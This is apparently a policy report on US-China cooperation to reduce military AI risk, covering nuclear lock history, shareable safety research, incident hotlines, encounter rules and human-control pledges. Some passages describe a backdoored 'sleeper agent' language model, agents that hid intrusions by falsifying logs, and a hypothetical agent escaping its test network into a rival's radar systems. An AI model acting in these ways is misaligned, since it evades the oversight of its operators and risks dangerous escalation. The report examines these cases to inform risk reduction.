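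That December, two months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a speech at an arms control conference in Michigan. The Soviets could read the speech. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) says that the United States shared basic PAL designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. According to the paper, this was possible because both countries clearly benefited from preventing accidental escalation, and because early PALs were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information.

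The United States had a selfish reason to tell the Soviets about the locks on its nuclear weapons, since a Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders might have destroyed an American city. Disclosure could also reassure Soviet leaders, who worried about West German crews near American nuclear weapons. It carried little risk, because knowing that a weapon has a lock does not help anyone open it.

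The Soviet Union later put its own locks on its nuclear weapons. It is hard to tell how much the American disclosure contributed, because Soviet leaders already had strong political reasons to keep their officers under control.

### Why later transfers failed

Later American governments shared less. In a 2007 article for *The New York Times*, David Sanger and William Broad reported that the Clinton administration had kept PAL technology from China because it feared revealing too much about American weapons. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Bush administration debated whether to share the technology with Pakistan. It spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its arsenal. The aid included helicopters, night-vision goggles and training, but not PALs. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thought this secrecy was nonsense and that any country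 with nuclear weapons should get such help.

Pakistani officials, for their part, suspected that American locks might contain a hidden "kill switch" that would let the United States disable Pakistani weapons. They could not rule this out without taking apart every device, and perhaps not even then. Pakistan says it has since developed its own locks. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was another obstacle, because it does not recognize Pakistan as a nuclear-weapon state and forbids the United States to help states it does not recognize as such make nuclear weapons.

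In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compares how the United States reached its decisions in the Soviet, Chinese and Pakistani cases. Those decisions are hard to explain by political relations alone, since the United States was on far worse terms with the Soviet Union in 1962 than with China in the 1990s or Pakistan in 2002.

Ding's explanation is based on the complexity of the technology. McNaughton could explain an early PAL in a speech. Later PALs were much more intricate and were built deep inside the warhead, so a useful transfer required tacit knowledge, which people learn by working together and cannot easily write down. Explaining where to install the lock could also reveal how the weapon worked. Scientists from rival countries can manage such exchanges only if they have cooperated long enough to trust one another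 and to know what they can safely say.

American and Chinese weapons scientists began working together in the 1990s, mainly on protecting nuclear materials, but the program ended amid allegations of Chinese nuclear espionage. Both sides had been enthusiastic about nuclear cooperation in general. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that China was a latecomer and "eager to learn," while the Americans were eager to resume the collaboration that the 1949 revolution had interrupted.

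Ding's explanation is persuasive, but it rests on a few cases in which several things changed at once. Between 1962 and 2002, PALs became more complex, the United States signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Americans grew more afraid of Chinese spying. We cannot tell from these cases how much each change mattered. Post-Soviet Russia's experience also suggests that good technical contacts are not enough. American and Russian laboratories worked closely after 1991 and improved security at dozens of nuclear sites, but Russia ended most of this work in 2014, when relations broke down over Ukraine.

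The United States and China now have limited technical contact. They opened a nuclear security center outside Beijing in 2016, but NTI (2026), a US nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers, reports that strategic competition has derailed official engagement there. Unofficial experts still met at the center in July 2026. If Ding is right, Washington could pass simple safety ideas to Beijing now, but anything that requires their engineers to work together would take years of preparation.

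### Which AI knowledge is safe to share

A permissive action link (PAL), which prevents unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon, does not make a missile faster or more accurate. This suggests a test for sharing knowledge about military AI, which is whether the knowledge would make a rival's weapon more effective when the weapon is already working as its operators intend. If so, sharing it would strengthen the rival's military. Sharing is much safer when the knowledge matters only if something goes wrong.

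Fail-safe design does well on this test because the idea that a drone should turn back when it loses contact with its operators, or stay out of certain areas, does not help it find or hit anything. But an enemy who knows exactly what makes a drone turn back can create those conditions, for example by jamming its radio. A military should therefore share the principle and let the rival choose its own settings.

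Operator training is also a fairly good candidate for sharing. American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, which showed that crews need to know when to doubt the machine. In 2005, the Pentagon's Defense Science Board published a short summary of what had gone wrong, which Chinese officers can also read. Better training may make a crew slightly more effective in battle, but most of the benefit comes from preventing mistaken attacks.

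Some test procedures are safer to share with a rival than others. Learning how many failure-free missions a system should complete before it can be trusted gives a rival little combat power. A large set of images that confuse target-recognition software could give it more, because its engineers can use the same images to train better software.

Robustness, the ability to keep working in unfamiliar conditions, clearly improves the weapon. Software that still works in fog is also harder to fool with smoke. Reliable targeting creates the same problem, since a program that can tell a fishing boat from a warship is less likely to hit the fishing boat but also finds the warship sooner. This is a difficult tradeoff because mistaken identity is one of the most likely ways for an AI weapon to start a crisis. A state can avoid part of the problem by helping its rival recognize only what the rival should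 not hit. For instance, it could share the radar signatures of its airliners but not those of its fighters.

Incident reports help other militaries learn about failures they have not yet had, but they can also reveal the sender's weaknesses. An enemy who reads that a drone gets lost when a particular frequency is jammed learns which frequency to jam. Delaying the report until engineers have fixed the fault reduces this risk, although older drones may remain in service without the fix. Even a report about the rival's own system can expose the sender, whose systems may share the flaw. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that an image altered to make one network misclassify it was often misclassified by others trained on different data.

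Many useful reports can leave out such details. For example, the Pentagon could explain to the PLA why officers believed the false report about the Chinese ship, without describing the chatbot or its classified sources. The embarrassment of admitting the episode is probably a bigger obstacle than secrecy.

### Would safer weapons lead to more weapons?

Fear of accidents is one reason militaries hold back new weapons, so a military that learns how to prevent accidents may field more new weapons. The test leaves out this effect, which could undo the benefit. In the earlier example, pB is 2 percent a year. If American advice halves the failure rate of each Chinese drone and China then flies twice as many, pB is still 2 percent. If China flies three times as many, pB rises to 3 percent, and the total yearly risk R rises from 0.6 to 0.7 percent. These figures don't count the extra encounters between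 the two sides' drones.

It is unclear from nuclear history whether this happens. The United States had about 7,000 nuclear weapons in Europe by the late 1960s, more than it had there when Kennedy ordered the locks. The locks may have made allies and commanders more comfortable with the buildup, but much of it came from a NATO strategy that predated them.

How much more a rival uses a system once it is safer should depend on what was holding the rival back. A military that grounds a drone because it keeps crashing on base will fly it more once the problem is fixed. But if that military has never worried much about the drone straying toward a foreign warship, a fix for straying gives it no new reason to fly more drones. It also has little reason to apply the fix unless doing so takes very little effort. A software setting that keeps drones out of an area might be easy enough, but months of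 additional testing would not be.

PALs were a fortunate case because both the owner and its rival feared unauthorized use of the weapons. An AI equivalent would be a way to keep outsiders from taking over a weapon, since no government wants to lose its drones to a hacker. The owner might then feel safe enough to field more drones, but its own commanders could at least recall them.

### Safety research that rivals could share

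Bucknall and colleagues looked at similar questions for AI safety research in general and identified four risks of working with a rival: the research could advance AI everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose other sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor (a hidden way to control a system). The table gives their ratings for four kinds of joint work.

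| Joint work on | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes sensitive information | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure, such as computers and software tools | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
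| Evaluations of AI systems | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

These ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements, and they mostly concern civilian AI. The researchers also did not estimate how much each kind of cooperation would improve safety. This omission matters most for protocols, which get the lowest ratings because they record what both sides already know. A protocol that teaches a rival nothing new will reduce accidents only if it leads the rival to apply what it knows. That could still help a military whose commanders ignore a danger its engineers understand.

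One proposed protocol is a standard for incident reports. Public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so they miss failures that stay secret. A common standard would define an incident, set how serious it must be to require a report, and specify what information goes to whom. Two militaries could each use the standard internally without exchanging reports, and they would at least mean the same thing by "malfunction" if they ever had to discuss one.

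Evaluations are riskier partly because a good test can show how to improve the system. Testers who want to know the most a model can do look for ways to bring out its best performance. For example, telling language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and some developers built the instruction into later models. A test that scores a dangerous ability can also guide someone trying to create it. Bucknall and colleagues see less risk in working together on tests of the systems that monitor and control AI than on tests of the models themselves. The military equivalent would be a shared test of a drone's automatic shutdown, which would not require discussing how the drone picks targets.

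A state may worry that safety tools from a rival contain backdoors, as Pakistan did about American locks for its nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing shared tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. This works better for ordinary software than for a trained model, which has no readable code that would reveal a hidden instruction. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to write safe code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior, so a sensible military would refuse a trained model from its rival.

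A written procedure is much easier to trust, because the recipient's engineers can read it, test it and build their own version. The Soviet Union, for example, did not have to install an American lock. To ease the Chinese suspicions that Xiao describes, the United States could offer procedures that it visibly follows itself and that do not depend on American products.

American and Chinese AI researchers already work together, which gives them an advantage over the nuclear scientists in Ding's cases. Bucknall and colleagues report that they collaborate more than researchers from any other pair of countries, and that China has been the Americans' main foreign partner in AI safety research since 2017. But most of these collaborators work at universities on research they can publish, so their contacts would help much more with general methods than with a fault in a classified targeting system.

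### The 2026 plan to exchange testing practices

On November 10, 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent said in New York that the United States expected to exchange with China "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release." He also expected an exchange on keeping human judgment in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be part of the official AI dialogue the two countries had agreed to in September.

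Bessent's plan was more specific than the September agreement. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that China's foreign ministry had described the dialogue only as a place to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI," and that the White House had used similar terms. Officials can exchange views without giving each other anything useful, but to exchange testing practices they would have to explain what their testers do.

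Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent presented their understanding on human involvement in military decisions as a major achievement. The Straits Times' report of his remarks, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, does not mention an exchange of testing practices. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's state news agency quoted Xi as calling for joint work to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. Neither government had publicly reported a testing exchange by early December. Officials may have swapped documents privately, but there is no public evidence of it.

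Two weeks without news does not mean that the plan has failed, but other parts of the relationship have moved faster. The two countries' new Board of Trade held its first farm talks in Beijing on November 23 and 24, and China's Commerce Ministry announced them the next day, according to *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (News, 2026).

Bessent's wording also fits commercial models better than weapons, because armies don't release models. The plan could still matter for military AI, because armed forces build on commercial models, as the Pentagon did when it put Claude into the Maven Smart System. Tests of how often a model invents facts would be relatively safe to share and might help prevent another false report like the one about the Chinese ship. Tests of whether a model can break into computer networks would be much harder to share, because they require expert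 knowledge of how to attack them. In the same interview after the summit, Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. An administration with that view is unlikely to tell China much about its cyber tests.

The United States could share some of the safer material without waiting for the dialogue, as McNaughton did with the locks. It already publishes its directive on autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon could also publish a general description of how it tests whether weapons meet the directive's requirements.

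## Incident channels and rules for encounters between autonomous systems

Shared testing methods would prevent some failures, but when one still happens, the other government has to work out quickly whether it is under attack. An incident channel is an agreed line that a government can use to report a serious AI malfunction to its rival or ask about one. Rules for encounters set out how ships, aircraft and drones from rival forces should behave near each other, to reduce incidents and make the rest easier for crews to interpret. In the earlier formula, a channel mainly lowers eA and eB, the chances that one side's response turns a failure into a conflict. Rules for encounters can also lower q, the chance of a harmful interaction between the two sides' machines.

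### A notification from start to finish

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent for network defense under a Pentagon contract. On a Saturday night the agent escapes its test network, and by morning it is inside a PLA network that carries data from air-defense radars. It copies configuration files there, following its instructions to look for weaknesses. Nobody in Washington ordered this or knows about it.

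Someone first has to detect the agent, and the company may fail to because an agent can hide its activity. The agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to do so by falsifying logs, according to VOA. If PLA technicians find the agent first, they will see an intruder working from rented servers, with nothing to show whether a government sent it. They may also prefer to watch it and say nothing, since a complaint would reveal what they can detect.

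If the company does notice, it has to tell its government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Existing rules may be too slow. California's 2025 law on advanced AI gave large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent danger to life. An agent that copies files without hurting anyone might not count as a critical safety incident.

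Officials then need a threshold for telling Beijing. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two governments to concentrate on incidents that do serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The agent in the radar network has damaged nothing yet, so it would fall below that threshold, even though few places are more dangerous for a misunderstanding. A threshold based on location would work better. It could cover any case in which an agent enters a network used for missile warning, air defense or nuclear command without orders, even if it does no damage.

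Both countries spy on each other's military networks, and neither will report its own spying. Before sending a message through an incident channel, an American official has to ask the intelligence agencies and Cyber Command whether the AI agent is one of theirs, and they may refuse to say.

The message also needs a named recipient and a named sender who can act at any hour without waiting for a cabinet meeting. Both sides must be able to authenticate it, or a third country could pose as Washington and tell the PLA to ignore a real attack. An ordinary phone call is poor proof of identity now that software can imitate voices. A written message on a dedicated encrypted line is safer, and it gives translators exact words to work from.

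A useful first message would be short. It would identify the network and the time of entry, state that nobody ordered the intrusion, and explain how to recognize the agent's traffic and what the Americans are doing to stop the agent. It should also admit what the Americans do not know, because a full investigation could take weeks and the PLA may have to decide within hours whether to disconnect its radars or put its forces on alert.

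Finally, somebody in Beijing has to reply, if only to confirm that the message arrived. Otherwise, the Americans cannot tell whether Chinese leaders disbelieve the message, are still discussing it or have not read it.

This process has seven steps: detection, the company's report, the threshold decision, the official's decision to send, authentication, the message and the reply. If each step worked 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the process would work 48 percent of the time (0.9⁷). The 90 percent figure is invented, and a real crisis would probably strain several steps at once.

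### What hotlines and notification centers have done

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's most important messages. The two governments agreed on a direct line in June 1963 and opened it that August. It used teletype printers rather than telephones because writing gave leaders time to think and reduced the risk of mistranslation.

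The best-known use of the hotline came during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when Washington and Moscow exchanged about 20 messages. On June 8, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and killed 34 of its crew. When American carrier aircraft took off toward the ship, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leaders that the planes were only going to investigate, so that they would not mistake the flight for an American entry into the war. Governments would use an AI incident channel for much the same purpose.

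In 1971 the two governments agreed to use such links to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. They also agreed to report signs of interference with missile warning systems, which could include interference by an AI agent. China is not a party to this agreement.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to create in 1987, handle more routine messages, mostly about missile tests and the movement of weapons. Their staff work around the clock and use standard formats. Under New START alone, the two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notifications between 2011 and early 2023. Russia then suspended its participation in the treaty but kept giving notice of missile launches. In November 2024 it used the centers to warn the United States about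 30 minutes before firing a new type of missile at Ukraine.

That is an impressive record for two governments on opposite sides of a war, and daily contact is one likely reason for it. People who exchange messages every day find out when the equipment fails or a phrase is ambiguous, and they don't need a president's permission each time.

The centers began handling cyber incidents in 2013. According to War on the Rocks, President Barack Obama used the hotline on October 31, 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about Russian interference in the American election. The message got through, but the interference was deliberate, and it is much easier to clear up a misunderstanding through such a channel than to change a policy.

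India and Pakistan have had a similar experience with routine exchanges. They have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every January since 1992, including in 2026, less than eight months after a four-day conflict. Their military hotline helped them arrange the ceasefire in that conflict. But in 2022, Pakistan complained that India had not used the hotline to warn it about the stray missile.

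### Rules for forces that meet

In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships and aircraft harassed each other at close range and sometimes collided. The American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in May 1967. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required ships to stay far enough apart to avoid any risk of collision and to use agreed signals when they maneuvered close together. It banned crews from simulating attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side. It also required each navy to give three to five days' notice of activities that might endanger ships or aircraft on the high seas.

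Officers from the US and Soviet navies met privately every year to review incidents, so a captain who behaved recklessly knew that one of his own admirals might have to explain it to the other navy.

Sean Lynn-Jones's *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985) cites a figure of about 40 potentially dangerous incidents in the year to June 1983. American navy officials thought this was far fewer than in the late 1960s, but better relations in the 1970s may explain part of the fall. Thomas Shugart's *Autonomy and International Stability* (CNAS, 2024) concludes that the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement made collisions and near-collisions rarer and less severe but did not end them. Rules of conduct can restrain careless captains, but they did not stop Soviet warships from bumping two American ships on orders in February 1988, when the American ships were asserting a right of passage through Soviet-claimed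 waters in the Black Sea.

The Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities, signed in June 1989, covered more than incidents at sea. It applied to troops who strayed across a border, harmful uses of lasers, and operations in areas where both sides had agreed to take special care. It also prohibited both militaries from interfering with each other's command networks in ways that could hurt people or damage equipment. There is no public count of how often either side invoked the agreement, and the Cold War was almost over when it took effect in 1990, so there is little evidence of how well it worked.

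Its wording is still useful for AI. The negotiators defined interference as actions that hamper, interrupt or limit the systems a military uses to control its people and equipment. An agent that crashed a radar network would meet this definition, but the agent in the invented case would not, because it only copies files.

### When Beijing does not answer

The United States and China have agreements that resemble the U.S.-Soviet ones. They set up regular maritime safety talks in 1998, agreed on a defense telephone link in 2008 and adopted rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014. Yet the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to the fall of 2023, more than in the previous decade. China blames American surveillance flights near its coast. Most of these encounters were deliberate, so a lack of rules did not cause them.

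On February 4, 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart soon afterwards, and Beijing refused. China's defense ministry later said the American use of force had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University offers one explanation: nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer." Shugart's explanation is that Beijing treats military contacts as a reward for good American behavior. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that Beijing suspended the hotline in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi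 visited Taiwan. The two sides agreed to restore it in November 2023 but have used it little since.

Both explanations are probably partly right, but they call for different remedies. If officers lack permission to answer, Beijing could authorize them in advance to acknowledge a message and pass on basic facts. If Beijing means its silence as punishment, better equipment and procedures will not help much.

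### An agreement for autonomous systems

*AI and International Stability* (CNAS, 2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement". It would aim to make autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles more predictable and to clarify how far humans intended a machine's actions. The agreement could be less formal than the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement and need not be legally binding, but Horowitz and Scharre thought both sides should write it down.

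The first part of an incidents agreement would govern conduct near other forces. A rival can see how close a drone comes and whether it gives way, even though it cannot read the drone's code. According to Horowitz and Scharre, the best rules are ones that a state would hurt itself by breaking. If an army fakes surrenders, for instance, its enemy will stop accepting real ones.

One proposal is for autonomous systems to fire only after someone fires at them. If every drone followed this rule, no two drones would start a fight. A country could announce the rule on its own, without waiting for an agreement. But programmers would have to decide what counts as being fired at. A flare, a jamming signal or a collision might qualify in one country's software and not in the other's. Commanders might also drop the rule in a crisis because, as Shugart points out, the side that attacks effectively first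 usually wins a modern naval battle.

The agreement could also include notice of planned deployments in disputed areas, and talks between the two militaries when one side has questions about an incident. Horowitz and Scharre would add a hotline for incidents still in progress. None of these steps provides a judge for disputes, so the two militaries would have to settle them by comparing evidence, as the American and Soviet navies did each year. In *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability*, Horowitz suggests a forum for this could build on the existing US-China maritime talks.

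Horowitz and Scharre also considered paint, lights or radio signals that would mark a system as autonomous. This is the weakest part of the proposal because many drones can switch between remote control and autonomy during a mission, and an observer who sees a light cannot tell whether it correctly indicates the drone's current mode. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal people trust but misunderstand could be at least as dangerous as no signal.

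A signal for loss of control, which Shugart recommends, is more promising, though it works only if both sides adopt it. Ships already have an equivalent, two red lights shown at night by a vessel that cannot maneuver. But an attacker could fake the signal to get close to a target. The agreement could discourage this by allowing any ship to jam or tow away a drone that shows the signal.

The last idea is to keep autonomous systems out of certain areas, such as a demilitarized zone or an airliner route. Agreement would be hardest in disputed waters, where it would help most, because staying out can look like giving up a claim. Shugart would let either side exempt its uncrewed systems from most of the rules at any time. That makes an agreement easier to sign, but it also makes it easier for either side to abandon most of the rules during a crisis, when they are meant to apply.

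Little work has gone into these measures. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether the agreement was feasible. One participant in the resulting workshop believed that people had spent more hours on such measures that day than in all previous years combined.

### Why seamanship does not carry over to software

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement could be short because it relied on sailors to fill in the gaps. International rules for avoiding collisions also rely on sailors' judgment, and require a captain to break them when that is the only way to avoid immediate danger. A captain can also follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war," an example from Horowitz and Scharre. For software, someone must decide beforehand how many meters count as too close and what to do when two instructions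 conflict.

A drone that follows its instructions exactly can cause an incident without malfunctioning. Current language models handle vague instructions much better than AI did in 2021, when Horowitz and Scharre thought that even the most advanced systems could not understand broad guidance. But most drones do not run such models, and a model that usually interprets orders sensibly may still interpret one differently from the officer who gave it.

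Captains also learn from incidents in ways that software does not. A captain who nearly causes a collision gets a fright and perhaps a reprimand, and other captains hear about it. Drones that share a program keep making the same mistakes until engineers change it. The change can then reach the whole fleet in a day, faster than any navy can retrain its crews, but it may also make what the other side has learned about the drones' behavior useless.

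People also behave differently toward uncrewed machines. In March 2023, a Russian fighter collided with an American drone over the Black Sea and brought it down, a risk its pilot might not have taken with a crewed aircraft. But governments react more mildly when nobody dies. In June 2019, Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike because he thought the expected deaths would be disproportionate. Removing the crew may make incidents more common and each one less likely to lead to war, though it does not protect the crew of a warship that a drone approaches.

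### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Washington and Beijing announced plans for an AI dialogue in May 2026. A former American diplomat warned in ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that earlier talks had turned into exchanges of grievances or collapsed over unrelated issues. In September, Treasury Secretary Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

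After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced the dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The White House announced that the two governments had agreed to call AI "super intelligence," but the Chinese foreign ministry's statement still called it AI.

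The US and Chinese armed forces are negotiating separately from the AI channel. They agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) also treats the memorandum as separate from the AI channel. Beijing is keen on the memorandum, but the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagree about what it should cover, according to Kommersant's *SCMP*, a Russian summary of *South China Morning Post* reporting.

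U.S. and Chinese officers and defense officials discussed crisis communication in Washington on November 2 and 3, though neither side's account of the talks mentions AI. The Pentagon's account, in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), mentions additional channels and faster ways to communicate. Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026) reports that China's defense ministry confirmed the talks ten days later and called them the fourth meeting of the crisis communications working group.

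Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, and Bessent later reported their understanding on human involvement in military decisions. Naval officers and other officials from both countries met in Shanghai from November 18 to 20 to discuss unsafe encounters. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported on December 3 that work on the military memorandum had been slow. Neither government appears to have announced by then that the AI channel was open or that the dialogue had held its planned November session. The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

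The agent in the PLA's radar network could fall outside both of these efforts. Bessent's Treasury has led the American side of the AI talks, and there is no public evidence that their channel covers military systems. The military memorandum may cover crises in general, but nothing public shows that this includes AI. The arms control department of China's foreign ministry handles AI, while AsiaOne reports that Washington has no single equivalent, so it is unclear which American official would answer.

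Researchers have proposed ways to close this gap. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wants a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, on which one side could report that an operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, prefer a standing body that would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. They would leave military AI in the physical world, such as drones, to existing defense channels. Their plan seems better suited to China's habits because it would give officials regular business before the first emergency, but it would take longer to build than a hotline.

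### Why a channel might not help

A government can claim that a deliberate attack was an accident. The United States told a similar lie in May 1960, after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. Washington said that a weather plane had strayed off course, but Khrushchev then revealed that the Soviets had captured the pilot alive. Lawfare points out that lying gets easier when a technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing, as AI often does.

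A claim that an intrusion was accidental is less credible the more often an attacker would make the same claim. Suppose Chinese officials think an intrusion by a US AI agent is equally likely to be an accident or an attack, and they expect Washington to claim an accident after 90 percent of accidents and half of attacks. A message claiming an accident then raises their estimate of the probability of an accident only from 50 to 64 percent. An attacker would be much less willing to send the message if it also had to tell the PLA how to find and block the agent. If Washington still sent it after 90 percent of accidents but after only 10 percent of attacks, the probability of an accident would rise to 90 percent.

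These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a channel should be used to send help as well as explanations. The PLA could test whether the American instructions stopped the agent without having to trust the Americans. Even if the instructions worked, the PLA should keep looking for other agents, because an attacker could sacrifice one to protect another.

The balloon incident gives little reason to expect quick answers from Beijing during a dispute. But an unanswered warning can still help as long as somebody reads it, so a written channel with a duty officer seems better than a telephone call between ministers. Regular test messages would also show each side whether the other was still reading.

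American critics worry that an incident channel could also expose sensitive information. In May 2026, Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that he doubted China was a trustworthy partner and feared the theft of intellectual property. His colleague James Lankford supported talks because both countries faced threats from AI. A notification would reveal little worth stealing, since it would usually need only times, network addresses and a way to stop the agent, not the model or its training methods. Triolo still thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well both sides protect sensitive information.

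The people who have even these basic facts often work for private companies. A company may hesitate to tell its government about an escaped agent because the news could bring lawsuits or lower its share price, and its lawyers will want to see the facts first. The Pentagon can partly address this by requiring its contractors to report an escape within hours and keep an engineer on call who can shut the agent down. Applying the same requirements to other companies would take a law.

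No reporting duty will work well for models that anyone can download, which include many of China's best. A developer has no logs of what other people do with such a model on their own computers. If an agent built on one were found in an American military network, Beijing and the company that made the model might both truthfully say that they did not know who had sent it.

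## Pledges of human control and limits on targets

An incident channel helps only after a machine has done something dangerous. Pledges of human control are meant to keep certain decisions away from machines, and limits on targets rule out some systems as targets, such as a rival's nuclear command network. Governments have made several pledges of human control over nuclear weapons since 2022. According to the US Treasury Secretary, Trump and Xi also reached an understanding in November 2026 about military decisions in general.

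### Promises about nuclear weapons

In June 2022, Britain's defence ministry promised to maintain "human political control" of British nuclear weapons at all times, regardless of how the armed forces used AI. Weeks later, Britain, France and the United States jointly promised, in a paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to maintain human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The United States repeated this promise in its Nuclear Posture Review that October and applied it to decisions to stop using nuclear weapons as well as decisions to start.

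These pledges are statements of policy, not treaties, and a later government can withdraw them. In December 2024, Congress made the American pledge a little harder to withdraw. It wrote into the annual defense law that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions.

The word "informing" matters because it commits the three Western governments to keep people involved in producing the information behind a nuclear decision, as well as in making the decision. A president could personally order a nuclear strike because software had falsely reported incoming missiles.

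China was slower to commit. In September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed nearly the same wording at a summit on military AI in Seoul, but China did not. On November 16, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Each government published this in its own account of the meeting, and the leaders signed nothing. Their wording covers the decision but not the actions that inform it or carry it out.

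Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call the Lima statement "a valuable first step" and say much work remains. AsiaOne cites a similar judgment by Lora Saalman of SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, who considers the statement an important point of agreement but sees signs that both countries are building AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. The Lima wording allows this as long as humans keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

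### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

The understanding of November 19, 2026 is much broader and much less certain. Bessent described it on CNBC the next day, as quoted in The Straits Times. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI, or "super intelligence," is the administration's term for AI). He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions," and later said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

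One of these promises covers any military decision in which AI takes part, which could include a drone's choice of route, while the other covers only the launch of a major operation. Bessent did not explain what makes an operation major. He also spoke of humans being "involved," which is weaker than being in control, because an officer who only presses a button when the system signals is still involved.

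The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations on* (2026), does not confirm either version. It quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It presents this as his own remark, not as an agreement between the two presidents, and does not mention the armed forces. It does record an agreement to draw up an action plan for relations between the two countries. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) shows that Xi had used the phrase about human control before, during his September visit to Washington.

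The two accounts are compatible, since leaders often discuss more than their governments publish. But the Chinese account is weak evidence of a new military commitment.

The United States had not published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared shortly after the meeting. Trump told reporters on November 20 that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails" (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026), which suggests that the guardrails still had to be negotiated. VOA found no mention of the understanding in any written statement released after the talks. On November 28, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had yet explained how the understanding would work.

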